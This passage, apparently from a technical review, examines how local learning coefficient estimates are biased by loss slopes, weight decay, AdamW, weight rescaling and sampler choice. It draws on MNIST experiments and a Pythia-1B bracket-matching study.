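Noise also explains why the two variance curves move in opposite directions from epoch 40 to 100. It made up 55% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59% at epoch 100. From epoch 40 to 100, the noise variance shrank by 290 while the remainder grew by 48, so the uncorrected total fell. The averaged curves move in opposite directions from any starting point between epochs 30 and 60.

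Comparing SIVE with the checkpoint-reference estimate can also show that a network is not at a quadratic minimum. At such a minimum, a direction that contributes s/2 to the checkpoint-reference estimate, where s is between 0 and 1, contributes s²/2 to SIVE, so SIVE cannot be larger apart from sampling and step-size errors. In these runs, SIVE was larger until about epoch 25, so the networks were clearly not at quadratic minima before then, although the checkpoint-reference estimate had been positive since epoch 9. SIVE was not larger in the later epochs, but that does not establish that the networks were at minima.

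The next table compares the four localization radii at which Cai repeated the estimates. The next subsection describes the test in the table's last column.

| Radius, relative to a typical weight | SIVE at epoch 40 | Noise share of variance at epoch 40 | Change in uncorrected variance, epochs 40–100 | Change in SIVE, epochs 40–100 | Change in SIVE without the linear part, epochs 40–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
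| 0.5 | 65 | 88% | −346 | +6 | −45 |
| 1 | 180 | 77.5% | −242 | +48 | −65 |
| 2 | 463 | 67% | −8 | +101 | −818 |
| 4 | 840 | 62.5% | +76 | +53 | −8,999 |

SIVE fell early and rose late in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius, which is good evidence that the pattern is reproducible for this small network and dataset. The size of the late rise is much less certain. At the largest radius, it was smaller than its standard deviation across networks (74), and the uncorrected variance also rose. The value at epoch 40 increased thirteenfold from the smallest radius to the largest, so the 77.5% noise share and the depth of the trough are specific to the chosen settings. The audit also used the same step size at every radius, so the effect of the radius cannot be separated from that of step-size error.

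### Subtracting the linear part of the loss

The late rise in SIVE could reflect a change in curvature or a change in the slope. Cai computed the full-data gradient g at each checkpoint and subtracted the linear part, g·(w − w*), from the loss at every state the chain had visited. The last column of the table above shows the SIVE formula applied to the remainder. The late rise disappeared. The average change was negative at all four radii, and the change was positive in only 3 of the 20 individual cases.

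At a radius of one typical weight, the rise of 48 came entirely from the covariance between the linear part and the remaining loss, which contributed +280. The variance of the linear part fell by 167, and the variance of the remaining loss fell by 65. Cai therefore describes SIVE as a diagnostic at a chosen scale and does not claim that it measures curvature alone.

The test does not prove that the rise is an artifact of the slope, because subtracting the linear part is a poor way to remove the slope's effect. The draws have already moved downhill to where the quadratic part of the loss has its own slope. Near the bottom of a parabola, the two slopes nearly cancel, so removing one leaves the other. In the direction with h = 100 and g = 1 from the earlier table, the slope adds only 0.002 to the variance estimate, but after the subtraction it adds 0.23. At large radii, the subtraction also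 extends the checkpoint's gradient far beyond where it describes the loss, which probably explains the change of −8,999. Changing the loss before sampling, so that the chain has no slope to move down, avoids this particular problem.

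## Replacing the loss so that the checkpoint becomes its minimum

Researchers can remove the sampler's downhill drift by giving it a different loss that has no slope at the checkpoint. They use this loss only to probe the checkpoint's neighborhood, not to train the model.

### Subtracting the linear term

The smallest change is to subtract the linear part of the loss before sampling. With g as the full-data gradient at the checkpoint w*, the tilted loss is

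L̃(w) = L(w) − g·(w − w*)

The tilted loss has zero gradient at w* and the same curvatures as L, so only the curvature term remains in the quadratic approximation. Computing g, the gradient of L at w*, takes one pass through the data, and the sampler then subtracts it from every gradient. For the invented checkpoint with a loss gap of 0.02, the tilted loss gives an estimate of 20.5 at nβ = 300 and γ = 1, compared with 14.5 for the ordinary estimate. At a local minimum g is zero, so the tilted loss equals the training loss and gives the usual estimate. In a test on MNIST, Cai subtracted the linear part only after sampling.

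Tilting leaves downward curvature in place, so a saddle point stays a saddle point. It can also send the chain uphill. Suppose the training loss rises from the checkpoint with slope 1 and levels off 0.5 higher. Two units uphill, the tilted loss is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 relative to its value at the checkpoint. At nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the density there is about e⁴³ times the density at the checkpoint. A penalty of γ = 300 prevents this.

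Neither problem could arise if the loss were convex in the parameters, because a convex function never falls below its tangent. A network's loss is not convex in its parameters, but the cross-entropy is convex in the network's outputs, so it makes sense to subtract the tangent with respect to the outputs instead.

### Comparing the model with itself

Let z be the logits, the scores that a model assigns to the possible answers before converting them into probabilities p. The cross-entropy for correct answer y is A(z) − z_y, where A(z) = log Σ exp(z_k), and the gradient of A is p. Subtracting the tangent at the checkpoint's logits z* leaves

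A(z) − A(z*) − p*·(z − z*)

The label y has dropped out. The remaining expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the checkpoint's prediction p* to the perturbed model's prediction p, which measures how distinguishable the two are. Averaged over inputs x, it gives the new loss:

K(w) = E_x KL( p*(·|x) ‖ p_w(·|x) )

K is never negative and is zero at the checkpoint, so the checkpoint is an exact minimum of K, even if the network is untrained. The volume law therefore applies, and the learning coefficient of K exists. The reference loss is exactly 0, so it does not have to be chosen, and the estimate cannot be negative. Each input's contribution to the gradient of K is also zero at the checkpoint, so random batches add no gradient noise there.

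A model with one parameter shows the difference. The parameter w is the log-odds of answering "yes", 90% of the correct answers are "yes", and the checkpoint sits at w = 0, where the model gives each answer a probability of one half. At nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the ordinary estimate is about −10, while K gives 0.44. (The tilted loss equals K in this case, because the log-odds are the parameter itself.)

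A convex function minus its tangent is called a Bregman divergence, and researchers first used it for a related problem. Influence functions estimate how a model would change without one of its training examples, and their derivation assumes that training has converged. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) replaced the loss with a Bregman divergence from the current predictions, which makes the current parameters optimal even if training has not converged. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, the method also penalizes distance from the current parameters, much as localization does here.

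Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to the learning coefficient in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their "behavioral loss" is the mean squared distance between the outputs of the perturbed and original networks, and they suggested the KL divergence for language models. They wanted to count the ways of changing the parameters that leave the network's function intact. The training loss is unsuitable for that because interesting networks are often not at a minimum and because two different functions can have the same average loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also measured volume with the KL divergence, to study networks far from a minimum without a localization term.

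### What happens to the curvature

*Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) writes out the standard split of the Hessian for losses of this kind. For the cross-entropy it is

∇²L = E[ Jᵀ W J ] + E[ Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²z_k ]

where J holds the first derivatives of the logits, W = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and y_k is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The first term is the Fisher information, the matrix that describes how fast the predictions change as the parameters move in each direction. None of its eigenvalues is negative. The second term multiplies the model's errors by the curvature of its outputs, and any downward curvature in the loss comes from it. In K, the checkpoint's own probabilities take the place of the labels, so the errors at the checkpoint are zero and the second term disappears. The Hessian of K is the Fisher information, and the quadratic formula becomes a soft count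 of Fisher eigenvalues above the cutoff γ/nβ.

Dropping the error term changes the learning coefficient as well as the sampling. Take a model that outputs w² for every input, a checkpoint at w = 0, and half the squared error as the loss.

| Target | Training loss | LLC of the training loss | Behavioral loss | LLC of the behavioral loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½w⁴ | 1/4 | ½w⁴ | 1/4 |
| −1 | ½ + w² + ½w⁴ | 1/2 | ½w⁴ | 1/4 |
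| 1 | ½ − w² + ½w⁴ | undefined (local maximum) | ½w⁴ | 1/4 |

The behavioral coefficient is 1/4 whether the model fits the data perfectly, as well as it can, or worse than it would at any nearby parameters. It measures how tightly the function constrains the parameters, not how well the function fits the data.

The second row is also a counterexample to the claim by Bushnaq and colleagues that the behavioral coefficient is never below that of the training loss. They correctly reason that identical behavior is a stricter requirement than equal loss, but the coefficient also depends on how quickly each loss rises once the requirement fails. The inequality can still hold in particular cases. For example, if the outputs are (cos w, sin w) and the target is (0, 0), the error is the same for every w, so the training loss has coefficient 0 and the behavioral loss has 1/2. The KL and training-loss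 coefficients are guaranteed to agree when the model's predictions match the true distribution, because K is then the excess population loss.

In general, K is the excess loss in a hypothetical problem where the checkpoint generates the correct answers. The free-energy formula applies to a Bayesian learner on that problem. Furman and Lau's deep linear tests also used data generated by the network under test, so their evidence for the estimator applies more directly to K than to the training loss at a checkpoint. One condition on the neighborhood can still fail, because nearby parameters that give identical predictions may have a smaller coefficient.

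### Bracket matching in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues carried out the largest study with such a loss. They asked whether the parts of a language model that matter most for a task are also the parts whose parameters the task constrains most. They measured all 144 components of Pythia-1B, which has eight attention heads and one feed-forward block in each of its 16 layers. The measurements cover all 154 published checkpoints, which are steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000.

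The task was to complete strings of nested brackets of four types, where the correct closing bracket matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The fully trained model ranked the correct closing bracket first at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations. Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit of 26 components by switching off parts of the network. Removing the directions in which early layers stored the list of open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it at 58.4–62.6%.

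They then perturbed one component at a time and used K, averaged over the positions of closing brackets, as the loss. A perturbation counted only if it stayed inside a region where the predictions were nearly unchanged. The main conditions were a divergence of at most 0.02 nats, a change in cross-entropy of at most 0.1 nats and a change in accuracy of at most two percentage points. These had to hold both at closing brackets and over all positions, and also when the perturbation was scaled down to a half and a quarter of its size.

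This region is tight, because a thousand ordinary training steps late in Pythia's training typically change the predictions by more than it allows. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that late checkpoints 1,000 steps apart typically differ by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte. At about four bytes per token, the lower figure is roughly 0.03 nats per token. The comparison is rough, because one figure is for ordinary text and the other for brackets. The same paper excluded Pythia-1B's checkpoint at step 116,000 because of anomalous weights. Ji and colleagues kept it, although one checkpoint in 154 can hardly affect their rank statistics.

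### Why ordinary chains left the region

Before relying on their own samples, Ji and colleagues measured how far SGLD moves the weights. They tested five single components and the full model at four checkpoints, running two chains for each of the 24 combinations with the ordinary cross-entropy on closing brackets. The table gives the median displacement of a weight at the end of the chain, relative to the typical weight in the same matrix. The last column covers the full model at the final checkpoint, where the loss without perturbation is 1.38.

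| Step size | Localization γ | Displacement | Chains ending inside the region | Loss of the draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005–0.000025 | 0.012–0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| 0.0000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The first row uses the settings of their own sweep over all checkpoints, with nβ = 1.77. The draws had a loss close to 10.8, the loss of uniform guessing among the model's 50,304 tokens. The next two rows use the standard settings of the *DevInterp* library, with nβ = 636. With the smaller step size, the chains fine-tuned the full model on the sampling data, and its loss fell well below the checkpoint's. The median estimate across the 24 combinations was −172.

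Replacing the loss with K would have prevented the negative estimates but not the displacement, which came almost entirely from the sampler's noise. Holding each weight within about 5% of its typical size requires a γ of about 700,000, at which only the penalty matters. At nβ = 636, the cutoff would be about 1,100. Raising nβ along with γ would lower the cutoff again, but the resulting distributions are hard to sample. When Ji and colleagues tried inverse temperatures of 100,000 and above with a more careful sampler, many chains failed the convergence checks.

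When draws travel this far, a published curve can be roughly the training loss curve upside down. Across the sweep's 154 checkpoints, the full-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the checkpoint's own loss. This would happen if the draws ended up at nearly the same high loss wherever they started, because nβ(E[L] − L(w*)) would then be roughly a constant minus a multiple of the training loss. From step 2,000 onward, when the loss changed less, this explanation accounted for much less of the variation.

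### Measuring the Fisher information directly

To stay inside the region, Ji and colleagues stopped using long chains. Instead, they added Gaussian noise of a fixed radius, scaled to the typical weight in each tensor, to one component's weights and evaluated K for each perturbation and its mirror image. At a radius of 2.5% of a typical weight, all 256 perturbations stayed inside the region for 99.96% of the component–checkpoint pairs they tested. At 20%, all 256 stayed inside for only 52% of pairs.

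At the smaller radius, the average loss matched its quadratic approximation to within 0.04%. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on the Fisher information, whose eigenvalue distribution was computed with the Lanczos algorithm for all 22,176 component–checkpoint pairs. The quadratic formula uses this distribution to give the estimate at any cutoff without sampling. At a cutoff of 0.0001, higher-order terms typically changed the estimate by 0.03%. Any singular structure in these components was undetectable at this scale, and the estimates added no information beyond the Fisher information.

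The count of constrained directions never leveled off as the cutoff shrank. It grew about fourfold with each tenfold reduction from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, and by factors of 6.7 and 8.4 over the next two reductions. The learning coefficient of K exists at every checkpoint, but no sign of it appeared at any cutoff tested.

Bushnaq and colleagues had proposed accepting this dependence on scale. They keep the tolerance ε finite and define the coefficient at that scale as the local growth rate of the volume, ε · d log V(ε)/dε. For a loss of c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.26 at ε = 0.01, where the quartic term dominates, and 0.495 at ε = 10⁻⁶, where the quadratic term dominates. The crossover between the two terms is near ε = c⁴, though the paper prints c^(1/4). They call the choice of ε an open problem and suggest basing it on the question being studied, for example on how much the loss varies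 between models trained from different seeds.

At a large cutoff, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace, defined here as half the sum of the eigenvalues. The study's main units scale each perturbation by the size of the weights at the final checkpoint. In these units, the Fisher trace of every component fell during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again late. When Ji and colleagues repeated the measurement for seven components using the size of the weights at the current checkpoint, the results changed.

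| Component | Final-checkpoint units, step 0 | Final-checkpoint units, step 8,000 | Current units, step 0 | Current units, step 8,000 | Either unit, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, layer 0 | 5.894 | 0.114 | 0.357 | 0.088 | 0.191 |
| Feed-forward block, layer 2 | 2.801 | 0.204 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.506 |
| Feed-forward block, layer 11 | 1.072 | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.161 |
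| Head 0, layer 0 | 0.167 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.054 |
| Head 1, layer 14 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.050 |

In current units, the trace was higher at the end of training than at the start for six of the seven components, so part of the early fall reflects the growth of the weights. The trace in fixed units measures how much the predictions change when a weight moves by a given amount, while the trace in current units measures how much they change when it moves by a given fraction of its size. Unlike the true learning coefficient, the Fisher trace depends on the choice of units.

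The late rise is also hard to attribute to the components' own weights. Ji and colleagues built hybrid networks from parts of two checkpoints and used them to divide each change in a component's trace among the component's own weights, the earlier layers and the later layers. In the typical component, the earlier layers accounted for the whole late rise, while the component's own weights slightly lowered the trace.

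### Agreement with causal effects

Ji and colleagues measured a component's causal effect by setting its output to zero and computing the divergence from the intact model's predictions. For each component, they calculated the partial rank correlation between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in this effect across neighboring checkpoints, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation across components was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of them. When they retested 33 components on an independent set of bracket strings, they got nearly the same result.

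Much of this agreement comes from a trend shared by the whole model. Pairing each component's Fisher trace with the median causal effect of all components, instead of its own, still gave a correlation of 0.50. For the values themselves, as opposed to their changes, the median was only 0.15. The sensitivity of the predictions to a slight rescaling of a component's output correlated far better with its causal effect, at 0.97 for changes, which is unsurprising because a slight rescaling is a small version of switching the component off. Controlling for this sensitivity left almost no association between the Fisher trace and the causal effect (0.07).

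The count of constrained directions at a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ was more specific to each component. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with changes in the component's own effect and at 0.13 with the median effect of all components. But it tracked the effects of the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47) much better than those of the 26 inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by responding more strongly along directions that the task already constrains, which raises the trace but adds no directions to the count.

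The study covers one model and one synthetic task. At the final checkpoint, an accept–reject sampler using K ranked the 144 components similarly to their causal effects, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among attention heads alone it was −0.18. The natural text had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified a circuit for it. The drop was smaller when all weights were perturbed by the same absolute amount, about 0.001, with correlations of 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text.

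## Accounting for weight decay and adaptive optimizers

Replacing the loss removes the slope at a checkpoint, but the estimate then no longer describes the training loss. With the training loss, a slope can remain even after training has finished. One cause is weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero at every step. Training settles where this pull balances the gradient of the training loss, which is usually not zero there.

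### L2 penalties

The simplest form of weight decay adds a penalty (ω/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ω is the strength of the decay. The penalized loss is stationary where the gradient g of the ordinary loss equals −ωw. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) prove in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that, for plain stochastic gradient descent, shrinking all weights by a fixed fraction at each step has the same effect as adding this penalty.

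Training a one-parameter model with loss L = ½(w − 1)² and weight decay ω = 0.1 stops where w − 1 = −0.1w, at w* = 0.909. The loss there is 0.0041 above its minimum, and the LLC of the minimum is 0.5. By the loss-gap formula, this gap lowers the LLC estimate by 0.12 at nβ = 30 and by about 299 at nβ = 72,382, which is Watanabe's n/log n for a million examples.

More generally, if a direction has curvature h and its minimum lies at distance c from zero, the loss gap is

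½hω²c² / (h + ω)²

The gap is largest, at ωc²/8, when h equals ω. In steeper directions the loss keeps the weight close to the minimum, and in flatter ones the weight can shrink without raising the loss much. Individually negligible gaps can add up. For example, a thousand directions with h = ω = 0.001 and c = 0.1 have a total gap of 0.00125, which lowers the estimate by 0.04 at nβ = 30 and by 90 at nβ = 72,382.

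The ratio of the length of g + ωw to the length of g, with g computed on the full dataset, shows whether weight decay explains the slope at a checkpoint. A ratio near 0 means the gradient and the decay term nearly cancel. A ratio near 1 means decay is too weak to matter and the network is still learning. Many training recipes exempt biases and normalization parameters from decay, so the comparison should cover only the decayed weights.

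### Decoupled decay in AdamW

Adam is an optimizer that divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. Adding an L2 penalty to the loss under Adam leaves the balance at g = −ωw, but the division slows the decay of weights with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter therefore took the decay out of the division. In the form that *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives, their AdamW updates weight i by

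wᵢ ← wᵢ − r [ m̂ᵢ / (√v̂ᵢ + κ) + ωwᵢ ]

where r is the learning rate, m̂ᵢ and v̂ᵢ are running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and κ is a small constant, often 10⁻⁸. A common value of ω is 0.01. (In the original version the base learning rate does not multiply the decay, so values of ω from the two versions are not comparable.)

The average step is zero where

gᵢ = −ω(√v̂ᵢ + κ) wᵢ

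Each weight therefore has its own penalty strength, ω(√v̂ᵢ + κ). Because v̂ᵢ averages the squared batch gradients, it is roughly gᵢ² + sᵢ², where sᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i's batch gradient.

Without batch noise, √v̂ᵢ equals |gᵢ|, so the gradient term in the update has size close to 1 unless |gᵢ| is about as small as κ. The decay term can match that size only if |wᵢ| is close to 1/ω. A weight at rest therefore has a gradient of practically zero or a value close to ±1/ω. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reach the same constraint in *Cautious Weight Decay*. They add that AdamW has not been proven to converge to such points, because it lacks a known Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall during training. With ω = 0.01, ±1/ω is ±100, far beyond the size of typical weights, so the loss would have almost no slope where noiseless AdamW comes to rest.

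When noise dominates the gradient, the penalty strength is instead about ωsᵢ. The table repeats the one-parameter example under AdamW with ω = 0.1.

| Gradient noise s | Resting point | Loss gap | Shift at nβ = 30 | Shift at nβ = 72,382 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.00005 | −0.0015 | −3.6 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.0042 | −0.12 | −301 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.125 | −3.8 | −9,059 |

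Quadrupling the batch size halves s, which roughly halves the penalty strength. Two AdamW runs with the same loss and ω can therefore settle at different points if their batch sizes differ.

No fixed penalized loss describes AdamW in general. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that if Adam's divisors never changed, decoupled decay would be equivalent to an L2 penalty with a separate strength for each weight, proportional to its divisor. (Their printed formula has one extra division by the learning rate.) They point out that real divisors change at every step. If the divisors depend on the weights, the decay forces may not be the gradient of any function. For example, if the noise in the first weight's gradient depends on the second weight, but the noise in the second weight's gradient doesn't depend on the first, then moving the second weight changes the decay force on the first, while moving the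 first leaves the force on the second unchanged. These two effects would be equal if the forces were the gradient of a function.

Some other optimizers avoid the problem. *Adam-family Methods with Decoupled Weight Decay in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that the limit points of its AdamD variant are stationary points of one fixed function. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows the same for the fixed points of Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices. Chen, Li and colleagues propose applying decay only to weights that the optimizer's own step is already shrinking. The limit points are then stationary points of the original loss, under the same conditions that the optimizer needs to converge without decay. But their main argument uses exact gradients. If batch noise dominates, the step shrinks a weight about half the time by chance, so perhaps half of the usual decay remains.

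AdamW's divisor √v̂ᵢ + κ can also become nearly constant late in training. In the networks from *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026), it was nearly equal to κ for most weights from step 30,000 onward. For those weights, weight decay then balances the gradient as an ordinary L2 penalty of strength ωκ would, and this strength is tiny for the usual κ.

A rough calculation suggests that weight decay alone matters little at the sampler settings now in use. It assumes three million weights of typical size 0.05, batch noise with a norm of 3 spread evenly over them, and ω = 0.05. At rest, the gradient then has a norm of about 0.05 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.0075. If the gradient at a checkpoint from such a run is much larger, the network was probably still learning. With nβ = 30, a gradient of 0.0075 gives a slope term of at most 0.0002 for γ = 300 and at most 0.05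 for γ = 1. With nβ = 72,382 and γ = 1, the same bound is about 295,000, which is too large to rule out a substantial effect from decay.

### Adding the decay to the sampler

Another option is to give the sampler the penalty that training used:

p(w) ∝ exp{ −nβ [ Lₙ(w) + (ω/2)‖w‖² ] − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² }

In Bayesian terms, the new factor is a Gaussian prior centered on zero with precision nβω, whereas the priors in Watanabe's theory stay fixed as the data grow. For ω = 0.1, the precision is 3 at nβ = 30 and 7,238 at nβ = 72,382, so a temperature sweep has to change the prior along with nβ.

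Adding the weight decay penalty (ω/2)‖w‖² to the loss makes the checkpoint stationary only if the loss gradient g and the decay term ωw already cancel. Otherwise, a gradient of g + ωw remains. For AdamW, each weight needs its own penalty strength ω(√v̂ᵢ + κ), where κ is the optimizer's small stability constant and v̂ᵢ is its running average of squared gradients, frozen at its value at the checkpoint. Published checkpoints may not include the optimizer state that contains v̂ᵢ, but one can approximate it from the squared gradients of batches of the size used in training.

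The sampler can average either the ordinary loss or the penalized loss, and the choice greatly changes the result. The table gives each direction's contribution at a balanced checkpoint with nβ = 30, γ = 1 and ω = 0.1.

| Curvature of the ordinary loss | Averaging the ordinary loss | Averaging the penalized loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.441 | 0.485 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 |

If we average the ordinary loss, the estimate is

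½ Σ h / (h + ω + γ/nβ)

The slope term is gone, and weight decay raises the curvature cutoff from γ/nβ to γ/nβ + ω. If we average the penalized loss, exactly flat directions also count, because the penalty curves upward in all of them. A million flat directions would add 375,000 to the estimate. The sampler should therefore use the penalty, while the average and the reference loss should leave it out. A published estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which loss was used for each of the three.

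The higher cutoff is a drawback only at low temperatures. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the cutoff is 10, and a decay of 0.05 barely changes it. At nβ = 72,382 and γ = 1, the same decay raises it from 0.000014 to 0.05, and the estimate can no longer detect directions with curvature much smaller than 0.05, however long the chain.

Published work rarely separates these two losses. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes training on a loss with an explicit L2 penalty, but defines the LLC for the loss without it. This definition is sensible, but it means the trained network is slightly away from the points where the definition applies.

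There is little direct evidence on how weight decay affects LLC estimates. Cai trained the MNIST networks without decay. Hitchcock and Hoogland trained the transformer in their attention-head experiment with AdamW and a decay of 0.05, but they varied only the sampler and its step size, and the sampler had no decay term. It would take little extra work to sample one set of checkpoints with and without the penalty, or to train matched runs with different decay strengths. The matched runs would need some care, because decay also changes the path training takes. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) reports that in fully connected networks, decay can lower the level at which the largest curvature settles during training, while in convolutional networks it mainly damps the oscillations of that curvature.

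### Changes in the size of the weights

Weight decay also controls the size of the weights, which affects an estimate even where the gradient does not. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying the weights just before such a layer by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. If L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c, differentiating shows that the gradient at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w, and the curvatures are 1/c² times as large. Doubling these weights therefore divides the curvatures by four without changing what the network computes.

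The LLC doesn't change under this rescaling, but an estimate with fixed γ does. For example, a model might have 40 directions with curvature 100 at the original weight scale, with nβ = 30 and γ = 300.

| Size of the weights | Curvature | Estimate with γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 7.7 |

The true LLC is 20 in every row, so a curve of estimates over training could fall by more than half just because the weights grew. Scaling γ with the inverse square of the weights' size, separately for each such layer, keeps the estimate at 18.2. Cai's rule, which ties the penalty's radius to the typical weight, does the same if applied layer by layer. When the chain's length limits the spread more than γ does, the step size has to grow with the square of the weights' size instead.

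In the image-classification experiments of *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025), the weight norm grew steadily in networks trained without weight decay, but not in those trained with it. The same fixed γ could therefore affect the shape of the two curves differently.

Networks without normalization can show the opposite effect. In a deep linear network, the curvature along one layer's weights grows with the size of the other layers. Furman and Lau tracked estimates while such networks learned solutions of increasing rank, and the estimates rose as the loss fell. They used the network's own outputs as targets, so the loss had no slope at the checkpoints. But their chains ran for only 100 steps of size 10⁻⁶, which limits movement along flat directions about as much as a γ of 20,000 would. Some of the rise may therefore come from larger weights rather than higher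 rank.

In layers whose output does not depend on the scale of their weights w, the loss with weight decay has no stationary point. Rescaling w leaves the original loss unchanged, so its gradient g is perpendicular to w and can never equal −ωw. Shrinking the weights therefore always lowers the penalized loss. In practice, gradient steps perpendicular to w lengthen it, and its length settles where this growth balances the decay. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) accordingly describes decay as acting through normalization and the effective learning rate. Adding the penalty to the sampler in these layers always increases the gradient's length, because ‖g + ωw‖² = ‖g‖² + ω²‖w‖².

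Furman and Lau tested a related symmetry. In a network with ReLU units, one can divide the weights and biases entering a layer by α and multiply the weights leaving it by α without changing the output. They varied α over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant up to sampling error. However, they set the sampler's step size for each layer by hand, using the known value of α. The correct multiplier for each step size is the square of the factor that rescaled that layer, though their text swaps the two multipliers. They acknowledge that in practice a sampler has to learn these step sizes from the data.

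The test shows that the estimator can be invariant, but not that an ordinary estimate with fixed settings is invariant. Adjusting the step sizes changes how fast the chain moves in each layer but leaves the Gaussian penalty in the original units. For the estimate to stay constant over such a range, the penalty must have been negligible or rescaled along with the weights.

### Preconditioned samplers

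A preconditioned sampler gives each weight its own step size. The RMSProp version of SGLD uses

ηᵢ = η / (√vᵢ + κ)

where vᵢ is a running average of the squared batch gradient and κ is again a small constant. The sampler uses ηᵢ both for the drift and for the variance of the noise. The Adam version also replaces the current gradient with a running average.

Adam also divides by √vᵢ during training, so both Adam and the sampling chain move a weight with small gradients farther than plain gradient steps would. On a slope, a weight with a small but steady gradient therefore drifts about as fast as one with a large gradient, and the chain continues training much as the original optimizer would.

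With fixed step sizes and a long enough chain, preconditioning would not change the sampler's distribution. The Gaussian penalty in Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode still measures ordinary distance from the checkpoint. If step sizes depend on the sampler's position, exact sampling needs a correction term, which the pseudocode omits. In a short chain, preconditioning changes what the estimate measures. By the 2/(ηT) rule, a chain of T steps restrains weight i like a penalty of strength 2(√vᵢ + κ)/(ηT), so the same movement counts as a greater distance in weights with large gradients. When AdamW is at rest, its decay weights each squared parameter by the same factor, √v̂ᵢ + κ. If the sampler's batch size and κ match those used in training, a short preconditioned chain therefore measures distance roughly as the optimizer does.

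RMSProp corrects only part of the effect of weight size. Doubling the weights of a layer whose output doesn't depend on their scale halves the gradients, so RMSProp doubles the step size, but keeping the estimate unchanged would require four times the step size. If √vᵢ is far below κ, the step size barely adapts.

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks with known learning coefficients: plain SGLD, versions of SGLD that use RMSProp and Adam, and two samplers with momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. They tested networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters at the most degenerate minima, using 50,000 steps per chain and γ = 1. The RMSProp and Adam versions tolerated a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters than at 10 million, and less clear at 100,000.

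In the larger models, the RMSProp and Adam versions also ranked pairs of networks well at smaller step sizes than accurate estimates required. When the step size is too large, RMSProp's estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible value, and its loss trace shows large spikes. The Adam version gets worse gradually, and its traces show no obvious sign of the problem. This is a good reason to prefer RMSProp when there is no known value to check the estimates against.

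Computing the coefficient at more typical minima takes a lot of computation, so Hitchcock and Hoogland could test such minima only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. In these networks, SGHMC and SGNHT performed best across both kinds of minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why both preconditioned samplers overestimated the coefficient at typical minima. If a network becomes less degenerate during training, this bias could exaggerate the rise in the estimated coefficient.

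Learning coefficients in deep linear networks always equal half the number of independent constraints on the weights, so the benchmark provides little evidence about directions where the loss rises as, for example, w⁴. Every test point was also an exact minimum, so the rankings don't show how well any of these samplers works at a point where weight decay balances the gradient.

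## Accounting for the learning-rate schedule

Even without weight decay, a network in training stays above the bottom of its basin, because each step uses a random batch and the parameters jitter around the bottom instead of settling there. A higher learning rate makes them jitter more. Most runs lower the learning rate toward the end, which is called annealing, and this can raise an LLC estimate in two ways. The parameters sink toward the bottom, which shrinks the loss gap, and the run can also move to places where the loss curves more steeply. Only the second effect reflects a change in the landscape around the checkpoint.

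### The height that batch noise maintains

Write r for the learning rate, as in the AdamW formula, because η already denotes the sampler's step size. Along a direction with curvature h, let x be the distance from the bottom and c the variance of the batch gradient's noise. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − rh and adds noise with variance r²c. The variance v of x stops changing when

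v = (1 − rh)² v + r²c

which gives v = rc / (h(2 − rh)). The average height above the bottom is ½hv = rc / (2(2 − rh)), or about rc/4 when rh is small. Summed over directions, the average loss gap is

ΔL ≈ (r/4) tr C

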